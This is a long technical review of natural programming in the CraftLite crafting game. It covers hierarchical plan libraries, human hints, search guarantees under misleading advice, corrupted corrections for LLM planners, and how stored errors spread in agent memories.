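| What the library holds for a pickaxe | A fixed list of actions | A fixed list of actions | A sequence that can include "get a stick" |
| If the stick recipe changes | The pickaxe program fails | The pickaxe program fails, and the system has to search for a new one | The planner can try another way to get a stick |

Suppose all three systems learned to make a pickaxe when sticks were made from stone and a plank. Direct programming and direct synthesis would have a program that places the stone and the plank, crafts a stick, places the stick with more stone, and crafts again. If sticks are now made from wood, the first crafting step produces nothing and the rest of the program fails. Direct synthesis may have a separate program for making sticks from wood, but it can't use that program inside the one for the pickaxe.

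It could still make clay if it found the right sequence from scratch. It would have to run the program for a wooden stick, place the stick and the stone, craft, place the sand and the pickaxe, and craft again. That sequence has seven steps, and 42 building blocks can form about 230 billion seven-step sequences. Natural programming needed only four steps at the same level.

The player can make direct synthesis easier by asking for the pickaxe first, which takes four steps. With the pickaxe in the inventory, getting the clay takes only three more. So direct synthesis can also adapt to new recipes, but the player has to do more to break up the goal.

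The difference grows with the number of items involved. A fixed program works only if all the recipes it depends on are the same as when someone saved it. Making clay from raw materials involves at least five recipes, for clay, sand, pickaxe, stick and plank. If another player's recipe book is chosen at random, the chance that all five match is 1 in 32. Natural programming instead needs the library to contain a working decomposition for each item, and these can come from five different people.

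If one of them is missing, natural programming gets stuck too. The inner proposer only looks up decompositions that have worked before, so it can't produce a new recipe for a stick while handling a request for clay. The planner might still find a longer solution at the top level, but the player will usually do better to ask for the stick directly, because the hint then applies to the item causing the trouble and the outer proposer can search for a way to make it.

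### Starting with smaller requests

Hernandez Cano and colleagues therefore describe the user's job as building a curriculum by choosing goals that are challenging but that the agent can achieve. After the planner fails at clay, the user has to work out which smaller request would help.

The same approach helps when a language model supplies the decompositions. In *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2026), a planner queried a language model for a decomposition whenever its library had none it could use. Most suggestions suited the immediate task, but some led to a dead end later. The planner couldn't identify which suggestion had caused the dead end, so it backed up step by step and kept querying the model for alternatives. When it started with an empty library, it exceeded its limit of 30 queries on medium and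 large problems in two of the four test domains.

The planner did much better when it first learned from very small problems. A language model solved each problem, and a program checked the solution and split it into parts, which the planner learned from the simplest to the most complex. What the planner learned also worked on larger problems, and it needed far fewer queries to solve them. When a human expert chose the practice problems, the planner needed no queries during the tests. But choosing them took considerable effort and knowledge of the domain, which a non-expert may not have.

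### Checking conditions before trying

Natural programming discovers that a stored recipe has stopped working only by trying it. Another option is to store the conditions that each decomposition needs. Xu and Muñoz-Avila did this in their 2025 system, which also used a language model to fill gaps in its library. After each decomposition, the planner checked whether the task's intended effects had come about, much as the goal test does in natural programming. If they had, it worked backward through the actions to find out what had made the plan possible:

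needed before an action = (needed after it − what the action brings about) ∪ what the action requires

In one example, a drone rescues a survivor named Maria by picking her up, flying to a safe haven and unloading her there. By working backward, the planner finds that the plan needs a safe haven and a drone at the survivor's location. It then replaces the names with blanks so it can use the same method for another survivor, John. If the only drone is somewhere else, the method doesn't apply, and the planner can leave it out of the search.

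This calculation requires a description of what every action needs and does, which CraftLite's planner lacks because the recipe book is hidden from it. The planner can see that stone and a plank once made a stick, but it has to simulate the recipe again to check whether they still do.

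## What the natural programming experiments measured

Hernandez Cano and colleagues tested natural programming in CraftLite twice, first with simulated users and then with 360 people. Natural programming did better than direct synthesis in both tests, except when the recipes never changed. Neither test measured how much the hints themselves helped.

### Simulated users

The simulation compared natural programming with direct synthesis, which also searches for plans but stores each one as a fixed list of actions. It left out direct programming. A simulated user started with the four raw materials and had two minutes to make six items, none of which was an ingredient of anything else. The user asked for an item and gave the planner up to ten seconds. If the planner failed, the user asked for one of the item's ingredients, and if that failed too, for one of that ingredient's own ingredients.

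Each chain of 20 simulated users shared one library, which they used one after another. The researchers varied *r*, the probability that a user's recipe book contained the second of an item's two recipes. They ran five chains with each system at each of three values of *r*, for 600 users in all.

The probability that two users have the same recipe for an item is *r*² + (1 − *r*)². A fixed clay program works only if at least five recipes match.

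| *r* | Chance that two users share a recipe | Chance that all five recipes match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | No difference |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 10% | Natural programming ahead |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | Natural programming ahead |

When recipes varied, natural programming also improved faster from one user to the next. Its advantage appeared only when recipes changed and fixed programs began to fail. The tie at *r* = 0 suggests that this advantage didn't come simply from better planning, which should have helped there too.

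The simulated users always knew which ingredient to ask for next. Real people might not, so the researchers also needed a test with people.

### The experiment with 360 people

Hernandez Cano and colleagues recruited English speakers in the United Kingdom and the United States through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site. They paid an average of $12.06 an hour, including a bonus of 40 cents for each goal item. Each person played for ten minutes. Twelve people playing one after another formed a chain and shared one library. There were 12 chains for natural programming, 12 for direct synthesis and six for direct programming, in which people write the programs themselves. The researchers matched the chains so that the fifth person in one, for example, had the same goals and recipe book as the fifth person in its counterpart.

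| | Direct programming | Direct synthesis | Natural programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 144 | 144 |
| Average goal items built | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.6 to 1.9 | 2.3 to 2.6 | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| Average submissions by people who built exactly two items | 156 | 81 | 63 |

People using natural programming built about a fifth more items than people using direct synthesis. A paired test gave a *t* statistic of 4.7, which would be very unlikely if the systems were equally good. But the test treats the 144 pairs of people as independent, and people in the same chain were not, because one productive early user could improve the library for everyone who came later.

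A standard correction divides *t* by √(1 + 11*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between the results of pairs from the same two chains. With 12 pairs of chains, the difference would stay statistically significant unless *ρ* was above about 0.3. So the advantage is probably real, but less certain than it appears from the original test.

Direct synthesis added 0.7 items over direct programming, more than the further 0.5 that natural programming added. Direct synthesis introduced the planner, the goal test and the hints together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

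The second step is easier to interpret because only the system behind the screen changed, so the extra 0.5 items must come from how natural programming stores and searches for decompositions. The comparison is a good test of the planner, but it can't show how much the hints helped, because both groups had them.

Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that untrained crowd workers can guide the system through tasks in a space of 30^87 configurations, but that figure describes the longest task the game can produce. The average of 2.9 items doesn't show how many people made anything that difficult.

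### Did natural programming improve faster?

If the shared library is useful, later users should build more than earlier ones. Hernandez Cano and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the number of items each person built and reported a slope of 6.24 for natural programming. The 95% credible interval was 3.3 to 9.3, meaning that, under the model, the true slope has a 95% chance of being in that range. So later users in the natural programming chains did build more.

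The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper doesn't give the slope's unit. The slope can't mean 6.24 extra items per user, since that would add almost 70 items over a chain, and the paper's graphs only go up to six. The researchers may have rescaled the users' positions in the chain before fitting the model. Under one common rescaling, a slope of 6.24 would mean about one extra item between the first user and the last, which would fit the averages.

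The comparison with direct synthesis is less certain. Natural programming's slope was higher by 3.4, with an interval of −0.5 to 7.1. Hernandez Cano and colleagues call it "meaningfully larger", but the interval includes zero, so there may be no difference. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a 96% chance that natural programming's slope really was higher. The simulation also favors natural programming.

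The gap with direct programming was much larger, at 8.6, with an interval of 3.5 to 13.5. Since 8.6 is more than the slope for natural programming, the estimated slope for direct programming is slightly negative. People who inherited a longer list of other people's programs may have done no better than those who started with none. Many of those programs would have failed under the new recipes.

### Did it take less effort?

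The researchers counted a submission each time someone tried to run a program or make a request. Among people who built exactly two items, those using natural programming made 22% fewer submissions than those using direct synthesis and 60% fewer than those using direct programming. With the same number of submissions, natural programming users built an estimated 0.42 more items than direct synthesis users and 1.25 more than direct programming users. The results were similar when the researchers compared people whose libraries were the same size.

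Submissions are a rough measure of effort, though. Someone who made 156 submissions in ten minutes averaged one about every four seconds, and many of these may have been single actions. The two systems with planners could take up to 30 seconds to answer, which left users less time to submit anything else. A slow planner could therefore reduce the count without making the work easier. This matters most for the comparison with direct programming, which had no planner.

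The people who built exactly two items may also have differed in skill between the two groups. Building two items was above average with direct programming but below average with natural programming, so the comparison is probably between some of the better direct programmers and some of the weaker users of natural programming.

Even with natural programming, people made about 30 submissions per goal item. Some must have been requests for ingredients, and others must have failed. Teaching the agent took many exchanges rather than the single explanation in the taco story.

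### How much did the wording of hints matter?

The most direct evidence about hints comes from a smaller simulation in the paper's appendix. Hernandez Cano and colleagues compared four versions of the outer proposer, the part of the planner that uses the hint to split up a request. Each version ran in five chains of ten simulated users, with *r* set to 0.5 and a 20-second time limit per request.

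| Version | How it used the hint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recency only | Not at all; it tried the 12 newest library entries and the basic actions | Slightly behind the next two |
| Similarity | It also favored entries whose stored hints resembled the new one | About the same |
| Similarity plus gpt-3.5-turbo | A language model also read the hint and suggested decompositions | About the same |
| Similarity plus text-davinci-003 | The same, with a different model | Best |

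The recency-only version did not use the text of the hints, yet it did about as well as the similarity version, which people used in the main experiment. The best version's lead doesn't measure the effect of the hints alone, because its language model also drew on library examples and general knowledge.

The simulated users' behavior may explain why the wording mattered so little. After a failure, they asked for the missing ingredients. By the time they returned to the original item, those ingredients would have been among the newest entries in the library, where the recency-only version looked first. The order of the requests therefore already contained much of the information a hint would have added. The game is also small, with 25 craftable items, so 12 recent entries may often have included the right ones.

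People ask for things in a less orderly sequence, so a hint might help more when someone asks for a clock long after anyone last made wire. In pilot studies, the similarity version seemed to work best with what real users typed, but Hernandez Cano and colleagues give no figures. A larger library should also make hints more useful, because 12 places would hold a smaller share of it.

Every group in the main experiment had hints, and none received deliberately wrong ones. To measure how much hints help, researchers would have to change only the hints and keep the goals, recipe books and planner the same. One group could use its own hints, another could have them removed, and a third could receive false ones. Without such a test, the experiments are much better evidence that recursive search over a shared library works than that hints help. People may have taught the agent more through what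 they asked for, and in what order, than through how they described it.

Hernandez Cano and colleagues acknowledge that CraftLite is rudimentary. They say a richer setting would need plans with variables and conditions, which natural programming lacks, and a better proposer, for instance one that uses a faster language model and considers the agent's current situation. They also note that users and the agent understood the goals in exactly the same way, which is rare outside a game.

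### Later experiments

There appears to be no direct replication of the study, but later work has tested some of its parts separately. *SkillComposer*, the robot programming system from Woods and Seifi, has both a checker and a library of skills, and the researchers tested it with each of them switched on and off. They used 40 requests and ran each version five times. The largest effect was on tasks with several steps that involved a person, such as feeding someone a peach and then a banana:

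| Version | Success rate | Average program length |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 1.5 function calls |
| Library only | 4% | 1.5 function calls |
| Checker only | 98% | 10.4 function calls |
| Both | 100% | 5.5 function calls |

The checker accounted for nearly all of the success, and the library mainly made programs shorter. On requests about spatial relations, such as moving a banana to the left of a can, success fell from 76% with the checker alone to 40% when the library was added, although the results varied widely. If CraftLite worked in a similar way, automatic checking could explain much of the gap between direct programming and direct synthesis. But the stored skills were fixed sequences and the robot's basic functions never changed, so the test can't show how well a library works under new rules.

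Two members of the original team also worked on *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people build libraries for themselves. Sixty people were asked to build a series of grid patterns from simple shapes, and they could save any part they made and reuse it later. In one experiment, the patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden part. The parts people saved most often were more useful over the whole series than those chosen by an algorithm that used only past patterns.

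This suggests that people choose reusable parts with future tasks in mind, which would help someone decide what to teach an agent. However, the researchers pooled everyone's choices and scored the most common ones, so the evidence is about the group rather than each person. The participants also gave no hints and had no agent to teach.

Other researchers have moved from games to robots. *Robotic Ultra-Long-Horizon Manipulation Skills via Human-guided Lifelong Code Generation* (2025) describes *LYRA*, a system that turns users' feedback into reusable robot skills and extends them through a series of tasks that the user designs. Natural programming users similarly build up from smaller requests to larger ones.

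*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compares a robot's performance with and without a person's words, a comparison missing from CraftLite. In this system, a language model writes a program for a robot arm, a person says what went wrong after a failure, and the system saves the correction as a skill. Six people first taught the robot to stand a cup upright on a table. The robot then had to stand a box upright on a shelf. With no saved skills and no further help, it failed for all six people. With the skills each person had taught it on the cup task, it succeeded for four. The result is encouraging but weak, because four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

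When people could also correct the robot during the box task, the saved skills reduced the average number of times it asked for help from 4.67 to 0.83. In a separate test on eight tasks, Chen and colleagues compared corrections from an expert with corrections from a model given camera images. The robot succeeded in 81% of attempts after the expert's corrections and 38% after the model's, so the content of the corrections made a large difference. The expert could see, for instance, that the gripper was releasing an object too far above a surface, an error the robot missed because its depth readings were faulty.

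## What a wrong hint costs when plans are checked

Hernandez Cano and colleagues never tested their planner with a deliberately false hint, so the CraftLite experiments don't measure the effect of one. That effect can still be calculated, at least for a planner that checks every plan before using it. With a perfect check and unlimited time, a wrong hint only makes the search longer, by an amount that depends on how much weight the planner gives the hint.

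### How many tries a hint saves or wastes

A hint works like a probability distribution over plans, with more probability on the plans that fit it. Suppose the planner draws plans at random from this distribution, checks each one, and stops at the first that passes. If the plans that work have a total probability of *p*, the planner needs 1/*p* tries on average.

If a library has 20 entries and a goal needs a three-step plan, there are 20^3 = 8,000 candidate plans. A planner that ignores the hint gives them equal probability and needs 8,000 tries on average. A good hint might raise the right plan's probability to 0.05, which cuts the average to 20 tries. A misleading hint might lower it to 0.000001, which raises the average to a million.

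Because the kind of hint isn't known in advance, the planner can hedge by ignoring the hint on a random 20% of its tries. Each try then has a probability of 0.8*p* + 0.2/8,000 of picking the right plan, which is at least 0.000025 however bad the hint is.

| Share of blind tries | Good hint | Misleading hint | Hint that rules out the right plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 1,000,000 | Never succeeds |
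| 1% | 20 | 446,000 | 800,000 |
| 20% | 25 | 38,800 | 40,000 |
| 50% | 40 | 15,900 | 16,000 |
| 100% | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Hedging at 20% adds about five tries when the hint is good and limits the average to 40,000 tries in the worst case. This is worthwhile unless hints are almost never wrong.

The planner takes the million tries because it keeps drawing the same bad plans. One that remembers its failures needs at most 8,000 tries with any hint. In a space this small, remembering failures limits the harm from a wrong hint better than hedging does. But natural programming can involve more than three million four-step sequences, and a hint that puts the right one near the end of the list has much the same effect as one that rules it out.

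### Guarantees for step-by-step search

Most planners build plans one step at a time instead of drawing whole plans at random. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, proved a limit on how long such a search can take. Their method, Levin tree search, uses a policy that gives every possible next step a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of a partial plan. The search always continues with the partial plan that has the lowest cost:

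cost = number of steps / probability

If the right plan has *d* steps and probability *π*, the search examines at most *d*/*π* partial plans. With the good hint above, this limit is 3/0.05 = 60. Random sampling takes about as much work on average (20 tries of three steps each), but an unlucky run can take far longer.

A search needs to consider a plan's length as well as its probability. Suppose a robot's policy starts by stirring the salsa with probability 1/2 and, after stirring once, always stirs again. Every plan made up only of stirring then has probability 1/2, however long it is. If the right plan has two steps and probability 1/4, a search that always picks the most probable plan will keep adding rounds of stirring and never reach it. Levin tree search divides the number of steps by the probability and tries plans with the lowest result first. The result is 8 for both the right plan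 and four rounds of stirring, so the search reaches the right plan after about four rounds.

A policy that gives the right plan almost no probability can still make the search impractically long. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest mixing it with a uniform policy, which treats all steps alike. With a weight of 0.8 on the hint and 0.2 on the uniform policy, the search examines at most 75 partial plans with the good hint and at most 120,000 with any hint. These limits are the earlier 25 and 40,000 tries multiplied by the three steps in each try.

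That kind of mixing trusts or ignores the hint for a whole plan, although people's hints are often right about some steps and wrong about others. The planner can instead decide at each step whether to ignore the hint. Suppose the hint gives each correct step a probability of about 0.37, which makes 0.05 for all three, and gives a step it gets wrong no probability. With 20% blind choices, the average number of tries is:

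| The hint is right about | Ignoring it for whole plans | Ignoring it for single steps |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 25 | 35 |
| Two steps | 40,000 | 1,100 |
| One step | 40,000 | 33,000 |
| No steps | 40,000 | 1,000,000 |

Hedging step by step works much better when a hint contains one mistake, but much worse when the hint is wrong throughout. It is the better choice if people usually get most of the breakdown right, as in "make clock with gears and cables".

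Orseau and colleagues tried a small amount of step-by-step hedging on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. With a neural network as the policy, Levin tree search solved every level, examining 6.6 million partial plans in total. Mixing in 1% of uniform choices reduced the total to 5.0 million. The search became slower on easy levels but faster on hard ones, where the network gave poor advice because it had learned only from levels it could already solve. A person's mistakes may follow a different pattern from the network's.

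The method also works when each step is a thought from a language model. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses it to decide which thoughts to pursue when the number of queries to the model is limited.

### One good sub-goal among many bad ones

A planner that can recognize sub-goals when it reaches them can tolerate many false ones. In the 12-step task with 10 possible actions per step, blind search faces 10^12 sequences, and one correct halfway point reduces them to 2 million. If the person names ten halfway points and only one is right, the planner can find all ten by searching the million possible six-step openings, then search a million continuations from each. That makes 11 million sequences, over five times as many as with a single correct sub-goal but about 90,000 times fewer than with none.

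*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) gives a more extreme example. A puzzle requires 100 choices between two options, and only one of the 2^100 possible sequences solves it. Halfway down the search tree are 1,000 clues, 999 of them misleading. Searching below every clue takes at most about 1,001 × 2^51 steps, which is still impractical but over 500 billion times fewer than 2^100.

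The reduction in search time depends on dividing the effort among the clues. A greedy search that commits to the first promising clue can take an extremely long time to recover if that clue is false. The paper's algorithm in effect starts a new Levin tree search at every point it reaches and divides the time among these searches by weight, for example by giving clues a higher weight.

False clues still add work. Orseau and colleagues prove that in puzzles like this one, the work any algorithm must do grows in proportion to the number of clues, so with far too many misleading clues, the advantage disappears. A cautious version of their algorithm limits the added work by giving later clues less weight. With 1,000 clues, its guarantee is at most about eight times worse than that of plain Levin tree search, even if none of the clues helps.

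These guarantees assume that somebody supplies the weights. In *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026) compute them automatically during the search. One version gives more weight to states that a learned estimate places closer to the goal, but never reduces a weight to zero, because the estimate may be wrong. It also makes sense to keep some weight on a sub-goal that doesn't seem to fit a person's hint.

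### How much to trust advice that may be false

Computer scientists have studied the same trade-off for many other kinds of advice. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (2019) evaluates each algorithm both with reliable advice and with advice that may be wrong. The survey *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) calls performance with accurate advice *consistency* and performance with arbitrarily bad advice *robustness*, and notes that improving one often harms the other.

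*Online Search With a Hint* (Angelopoulos, 2020) works out the trade-off for a person searching for a target on an endless road, given a hint to go left or right. Someone who always trusts the hint walks straight to the target if it is right and walks forever if it is wrong. Someone who ignores it can go back and forth, doubling the distance each time, and never walk more than nine times the distance to the target. Strategies in between go farther in the suggested direction before turning back. One of them walks at most 6.3 times the distance to the target if the hint is right and 14.3 times if it is wrong.

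*Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) also uses random hedging. It studies programs that have to make a series of decisions without knowing what comes next. Each piece of guidance has a fixed chance of being bad, and bad guidance can be as harmful as possible. The programs follow the guidance with a set probability and otherwise ignore it.

They apply the rule to caching, where a computer with limited fast memory has to decide what to remove from it. If the computer follows the guidance 80% of the time and the guidance is perfect, its performance is guaranteed to be within a factor of 2.5 of the best possible. If the guidance is entirely bad, the guarantee is at most five times worse than without guidance. The same factor of five separates the 8,000 and 40,000 tries of the planner above. But the computer can't undo a bad removal, while a planner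 that tests its plans in simulation loses only time.

Dallot and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats each piece of guidance as independently right or wrong, which is optimistic for hints. A player who thinks the game has cables will probably mention them in every hint about wire, and someone who mistakenly thinks a food is in the fridge will be wrong each time they suggest cooking it.

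### When a wrong hint costs more than time

In practice, a delay can become a failure. The people in the CraftLite experiment had a 30-second limit on each request. If a planner checks 100 plans a second, which is an invented but convenient speed, it can make 3,000 random tries before the limit. In the example with 8,000 candidates, its chance of success would be:

| How the planner uses the hint | Chance of success in 30 seconds |
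|---|---|
| Trusts a good hint | Over 99.9% |
| Ignores the hint | 31% |
| Hedges 20% on a misleading hint | 7% |
| Trusts a misleading hint | 0.3% |

Hedging keeps the average search from becoming enormous, but it doesn't help much if time runs out before the search finishes. Each timeout also uses up 30 seconds of a player's ten-minute session. The player can't tell from a timeout whether the hint was wrong, the goal was too hard, or the planner needed a few more seconds.

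A wrong hint can do more lasting damage when the planner works from a shortlist. Natural programming splits up a request using only the basic actions and the 12 library entries that score highest for recency and similarity to the hint. Going by the paper's appendix, a wrong hint could push the entry the planner needs off that list, although Hernandez Cano and colleagues don't report a case of this.

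For example, suppose a player wants a clock, and the library has 40 entries evenly spaced in recency. The entry for wire is in the middle, with a recency score of about 0.5 out of 1. If a good hint adds 0.8 for similarity, its total is 1.3, and it should easily make the list. If a hint about bread adds only 0.1, its total is 0.6. Sixteen newer entries score higher than that on recency alone, so wire is left off the list, and more time won't change that.

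The planner may still build the wire from basic actions. If the wire's ingredients are already in the inventory, placing both and crafting takes three steps instead of the one step "get wire". With 42 building blocks, two extra steps multiply the number of possible sequences by 42^2 = 1,764. A safer shortlist would reserve one or two places for entries chosen at random, so that no hint could exclude an entry every time. In the existing system, the player can ask for wire first, which makes it one of the newest entries.

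### An experiment with corrupted corrections

Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, measured what happens when some of the advice given to a planner is false. They asked a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to plan routes through small mazes. Such models often plan routes that go through walls. During training on 60 mazes, a program found the first impossible move in each failed plan and added a correction to the model's instructions, listing the moves that were possible from that square. The researchers then tested the model on 100 new mazes without adding further corrections.

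In some versions, the researchers randomly corrupted a share of the corrections by adding an impossible move, removing a possible one, or replacing one move with another. In another version, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the corrections.

| Source of the corrections | Plans without impossible moves | Plans that also reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Program, no corruption | 57% | 55% |
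| Program, 10% corrupted | 51% | 48% |
| Program, 20% corrupted | 47% | 46% |
| Program, 50% corrupted | 36% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 35% |

With only 100 test mazes, the drop from 55% to 48% could be chance, but the drop to 35% is too large for that. Bad corrections hurt performance, but the other corrections were still useful. The closest comparison without corrections is the same model with a simpler prompt, which succeeded 19% of the time.

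Accuracy also seems to have mattered more than timing, but only when the model could see a map of the maze. In a related test with the map, the researchers gave the model correct examples from random squares instead of the squares where it had gone wrong, and it succeeded 51% of the time. Without the map, it succeeded 8% of the time with random examples and 30% of the time with targeted corrections.

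The experiment is only indirect evidence about people's hints. No person wrote the corrections, and even in the corrupted versions, a program always found the right place for them. Random corruption also produces errors that don't agree with each other, while a person with a false belief may repeat the same error many times. A correction also lists the possible moves from one square, so it is much narrower than a suggestion about how to break up a goal.

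The maze results show how much a checker could help when the model acts. The model had only one attempt per maze, so bad corrections led directly to failed plans. If a program could check each plan and have the model try again after a failure, and if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the model would need 1.8 attempts on average with clean corrections and 2.9 with half of them corrupted. In reality, the model would probably fail some mazes on every attempt.

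### When the goal test passes a bad plan

All of this assumes that a plan that passes the test will work. In CraftLite it will, because the simulation has the same rules as the game. A household robot's simulation will have mistakes, so a wrong hint can not only slow the robot down but also lead to a plan that passes the test and fails in the home.

Suppose the simulation wrongly passes a fraction *f* of the bad plans. The chance that the first plan to pass is a good one is

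*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is again the right plan's probability. If the simulation is wrong about one bad plan in a thousand, the planner with the good hint will accept a bad plan about 2% of the time. A planner that ignores the hint will do so 89% of the time, because it tries thousands of bad plans before the right one and a few of them are likely to pass. With the misleading hint, the figure is 99.9%, and hedging reduces it only to 97%. So a good hint makes the result more reliable as well as faster, and an imperfect test gives the least protection when the hint is worst.

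The formula treats the simulation's mistakes as unrelated to the hint, which may be too optimistic. If the same person supplies both the hint and the robot's model of the kitchen, both may include meat that somebody ate last night. The hint then leads the planner to a plan that uses the missing meat, and the plan wrongly passes the simulated test.

Testing plans also has to be harmless. In simulation, a failed recipe uses up no ingredients, but a robot that tests its plans in a real kitchen might go through 20 pieces of meat even with the good hint. Some mistakes can't be undone. A Sokoban player who pushes a box into a corner can never get it out, even though every push may have been allowed. In Kumar and Cohen's tests on a version with one box, corrections helped another model, DeepSeek V3, avoid forbidden moves in 46% of its plans, but only 20% reached the goal. A program that checks only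 whether each move is allowed won't detect that the puzzle has become unsolvable. One that simulates the whole plan before anyone moves the box will detect the failure in time.

### When the stated goal is not what the person wants

Even a perfect simulation can only check a plan against the goal it was given. In an earlier version of their paper, Hernandez Cano and colleagues describe how people instruct each other with goals and guidelines. The goal limits which outcomes are acceptable, and the guidelines make it easier to find one. Natural programming divides a request in the same way, into a goal that stays fixed and a hint, any part of which can be ignored.

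Suppose a player wants a pickaxe, which takes a stick and stone. The player has stone, a plank, some wood, and one stick that they are saving for something else. The library has no entry for a pickaxe, and natural programming tries short sequences first, so it finds "place the stick, place the stone, craft". The player gets a pickaxe but loses the stick. The test returns 1 because nobody told the system to keep the stick.

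Mentioning the new stick in the hint might not help. Suppose the player types "make a new stick from the wood, then add stone". A plan that starts by making a stick needs at least four steps, and the planner will stop at the three-step plan before it gets that far. The hint affects which sequences of a given length the planner tries first, but it can't make the planner reject a shorter one that passes the test, even if the player meant the new stick as a requirement.

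A hint can also be right when the goal is wrong. Suppose someone types "make clock with gears and cables" without choosing a goal. Natural programming suggests a light bulb, because the most similar hint in its library is about making one from wire, and the player clicks yes without reading. Anyone reading the hint would know that the player wanted a clock. But the planner's goal is now a light bulb, so if it makes a clock, the test returns 0.

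A planner could catch some of these mistakes by comparing a plan with the hint before accepting it. If the hint made that plan very unlikely, either the hint or the goal is probably wrong. The comparison doesn't show which, but it gives the planner a good reason to ask before acting. This check would catch the light bulb mistake, but it wouldn't save the stick if the player had typed only "pickaxe from stick and stone", because the plan fits that hint perfectly.

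Protecting the old stick requires a stricter test, such as one that returns 1 only if there is a new pickaxe and the stick is still there. Some wishes also concern what happens along the way. A cook may not want raw meat on the board where the salsa is being made, even if the robot cleans the board afterwards. A test that looks only at the finished taco can't detect this. The earlier version of natural programming has the same limit because it defines goals as conditions on the final state. The later definition covers the whole sequence of states, so it could express the cook's wish. But CraftLite players can only choose an item from a menu, and the cook would need an expert to write the test.

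## Storing decompositions and reusing them for other people

In natural programming, the planner adds a plan's decompositions to the shared library only after the plan passes the goal test. Later players then inherit those decompositions, including any faults the test didn't catch.

### What a successful plan leaves behind

A library entry contains a goal, a hint and the steps that worked. It doesn't include the recipe book or the player's inventory, although the steps may have worked only because of them. The library excerpt in Hernandez Cano and colleagues' appendix has four ways of making clay, all stored under the same hint, which is to craft clay with sand and a pickaxe.

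| Stored steps | What the player must already have |
|---|---|
| Get a pickaxe, place the pickaxe and the sand, craft | Sand |
| Place a stick and stone, craft, get sand, get sand, place the pickaxe and the sand, craft | A stick and stone |
| Get a pickaxe, get sand, place both, craft | Neither ingredient |
| Get sand, place the pickaxe and the sand, craft | A pickaxe |

Only the third entry uses sub-goals for both ingredients. The first and last passed because the player already had the other ingredient, and they will fail for anyone who doesn't have it. The second gets sand twice. It also spells out one recipe for a pickaxe instead of using the sub-goal "get a pickaxe", so it fails for players with the other recipe.

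The planner stores an entry again each time it works, and the printed excerpt lists one way of making a hut four times. Hernandez Cano and colleagues expect the frequency score to demote wasteful entries over time, because those succeed less often. But recency counts for more than frequency, and the planner stops at the first decomposition that passes. If the wasteful clay entry is the newest and still works, the planner will use it and store it again, raising its scores, without trying a better one.

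A wrong hint can also stay in the library after the planner has worked around it. Suppose a player mistakenly types "make glass with wool", and the planner finds a correct way to make glass anyway. The algorithm stores that plan under the player's wording. When a later player types "make cloth with wool", the glass entry looks relevant and may take one of the 12 places on the planner's shortlist. If that player hasn't chosen a goal, the system may suggest glass. This is an inference from the algorithm, and Hernandez Cano and colleagues report no such case. The damage should be limited, because the planner ignores stored hints below the first split and still tests every result.

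Favoring recent entries works well within a session, when the recipes stay the same, but less well when a new player arrives. Suppose 75% of players have one recipe for a stick and 25% have the other. A planner that first tries what worked for the last player will be right 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% if it first tries the more common recipe. A planner could start each session with the most frequent entry and switch to the most recent one after the player's first stick.

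### How stored errors spread

Every CraftLite entry has reached its goal at least once. An agent without a goal test can store plans that never worked and then copy them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues measured the effect in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), using three agents that ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each agent looked up similar past cases and used them as examples.

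| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases that passed a comparison with the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. An agent could therefore copy an error, store the copy, and later retrieve both. To confirm this, Xiong and colleagues had the driving agent look up the same cases but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones, and performance improved immediately. When the agent stored everything, the performance gap between the two versions grew as it handled more cases.

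A language model's approval was an unreliable filter for additions to an agent's memory. It helped a lot with hospital records, but the driving agent did worse with the approved additions than with none, because its original memory contained only correct examples.

### Building skills from repeated steps

SkillComposer, the robot programming system from Woods and Seifi, stores whole programs and then looks for reusable parts. Each program must pass a language model's check against the request and then a format check. The robot runs the program in simulation, and the system adds it to a collection. An algorithm called Stitch searches the collection for recurring sequences of steps, favoring those that would shorten the collection most if a single name replaced them. It leaves blanks for details that vary, such as which object to move. The system keeps up to ten of these sequences as skills,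 and another language model names and describes them. One of these skills hands an object to the user.

The system repeats this search after every accepted program, so its skills change as the user asks for new things. But Stitch favors repeated steps, whether or not they achieved what the user wanted. Woods and Seifi don't describe any check of the result between running a program and storing it, so a recurring mistake could become a named skill.

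The library also depends on the checker. On tasks that required planning, such as stacking cubes, the robot succeeded 8% of the time without the library or the checker and never with the library alone. It succeeded 68% of the time with the checker alone and 76% with both, a small difference given how much the results varied. The library's clearer benefit was speed, as it cut the time needed to produce an accepted program from 54 seconds to 28 on feeding tasks with several steps.

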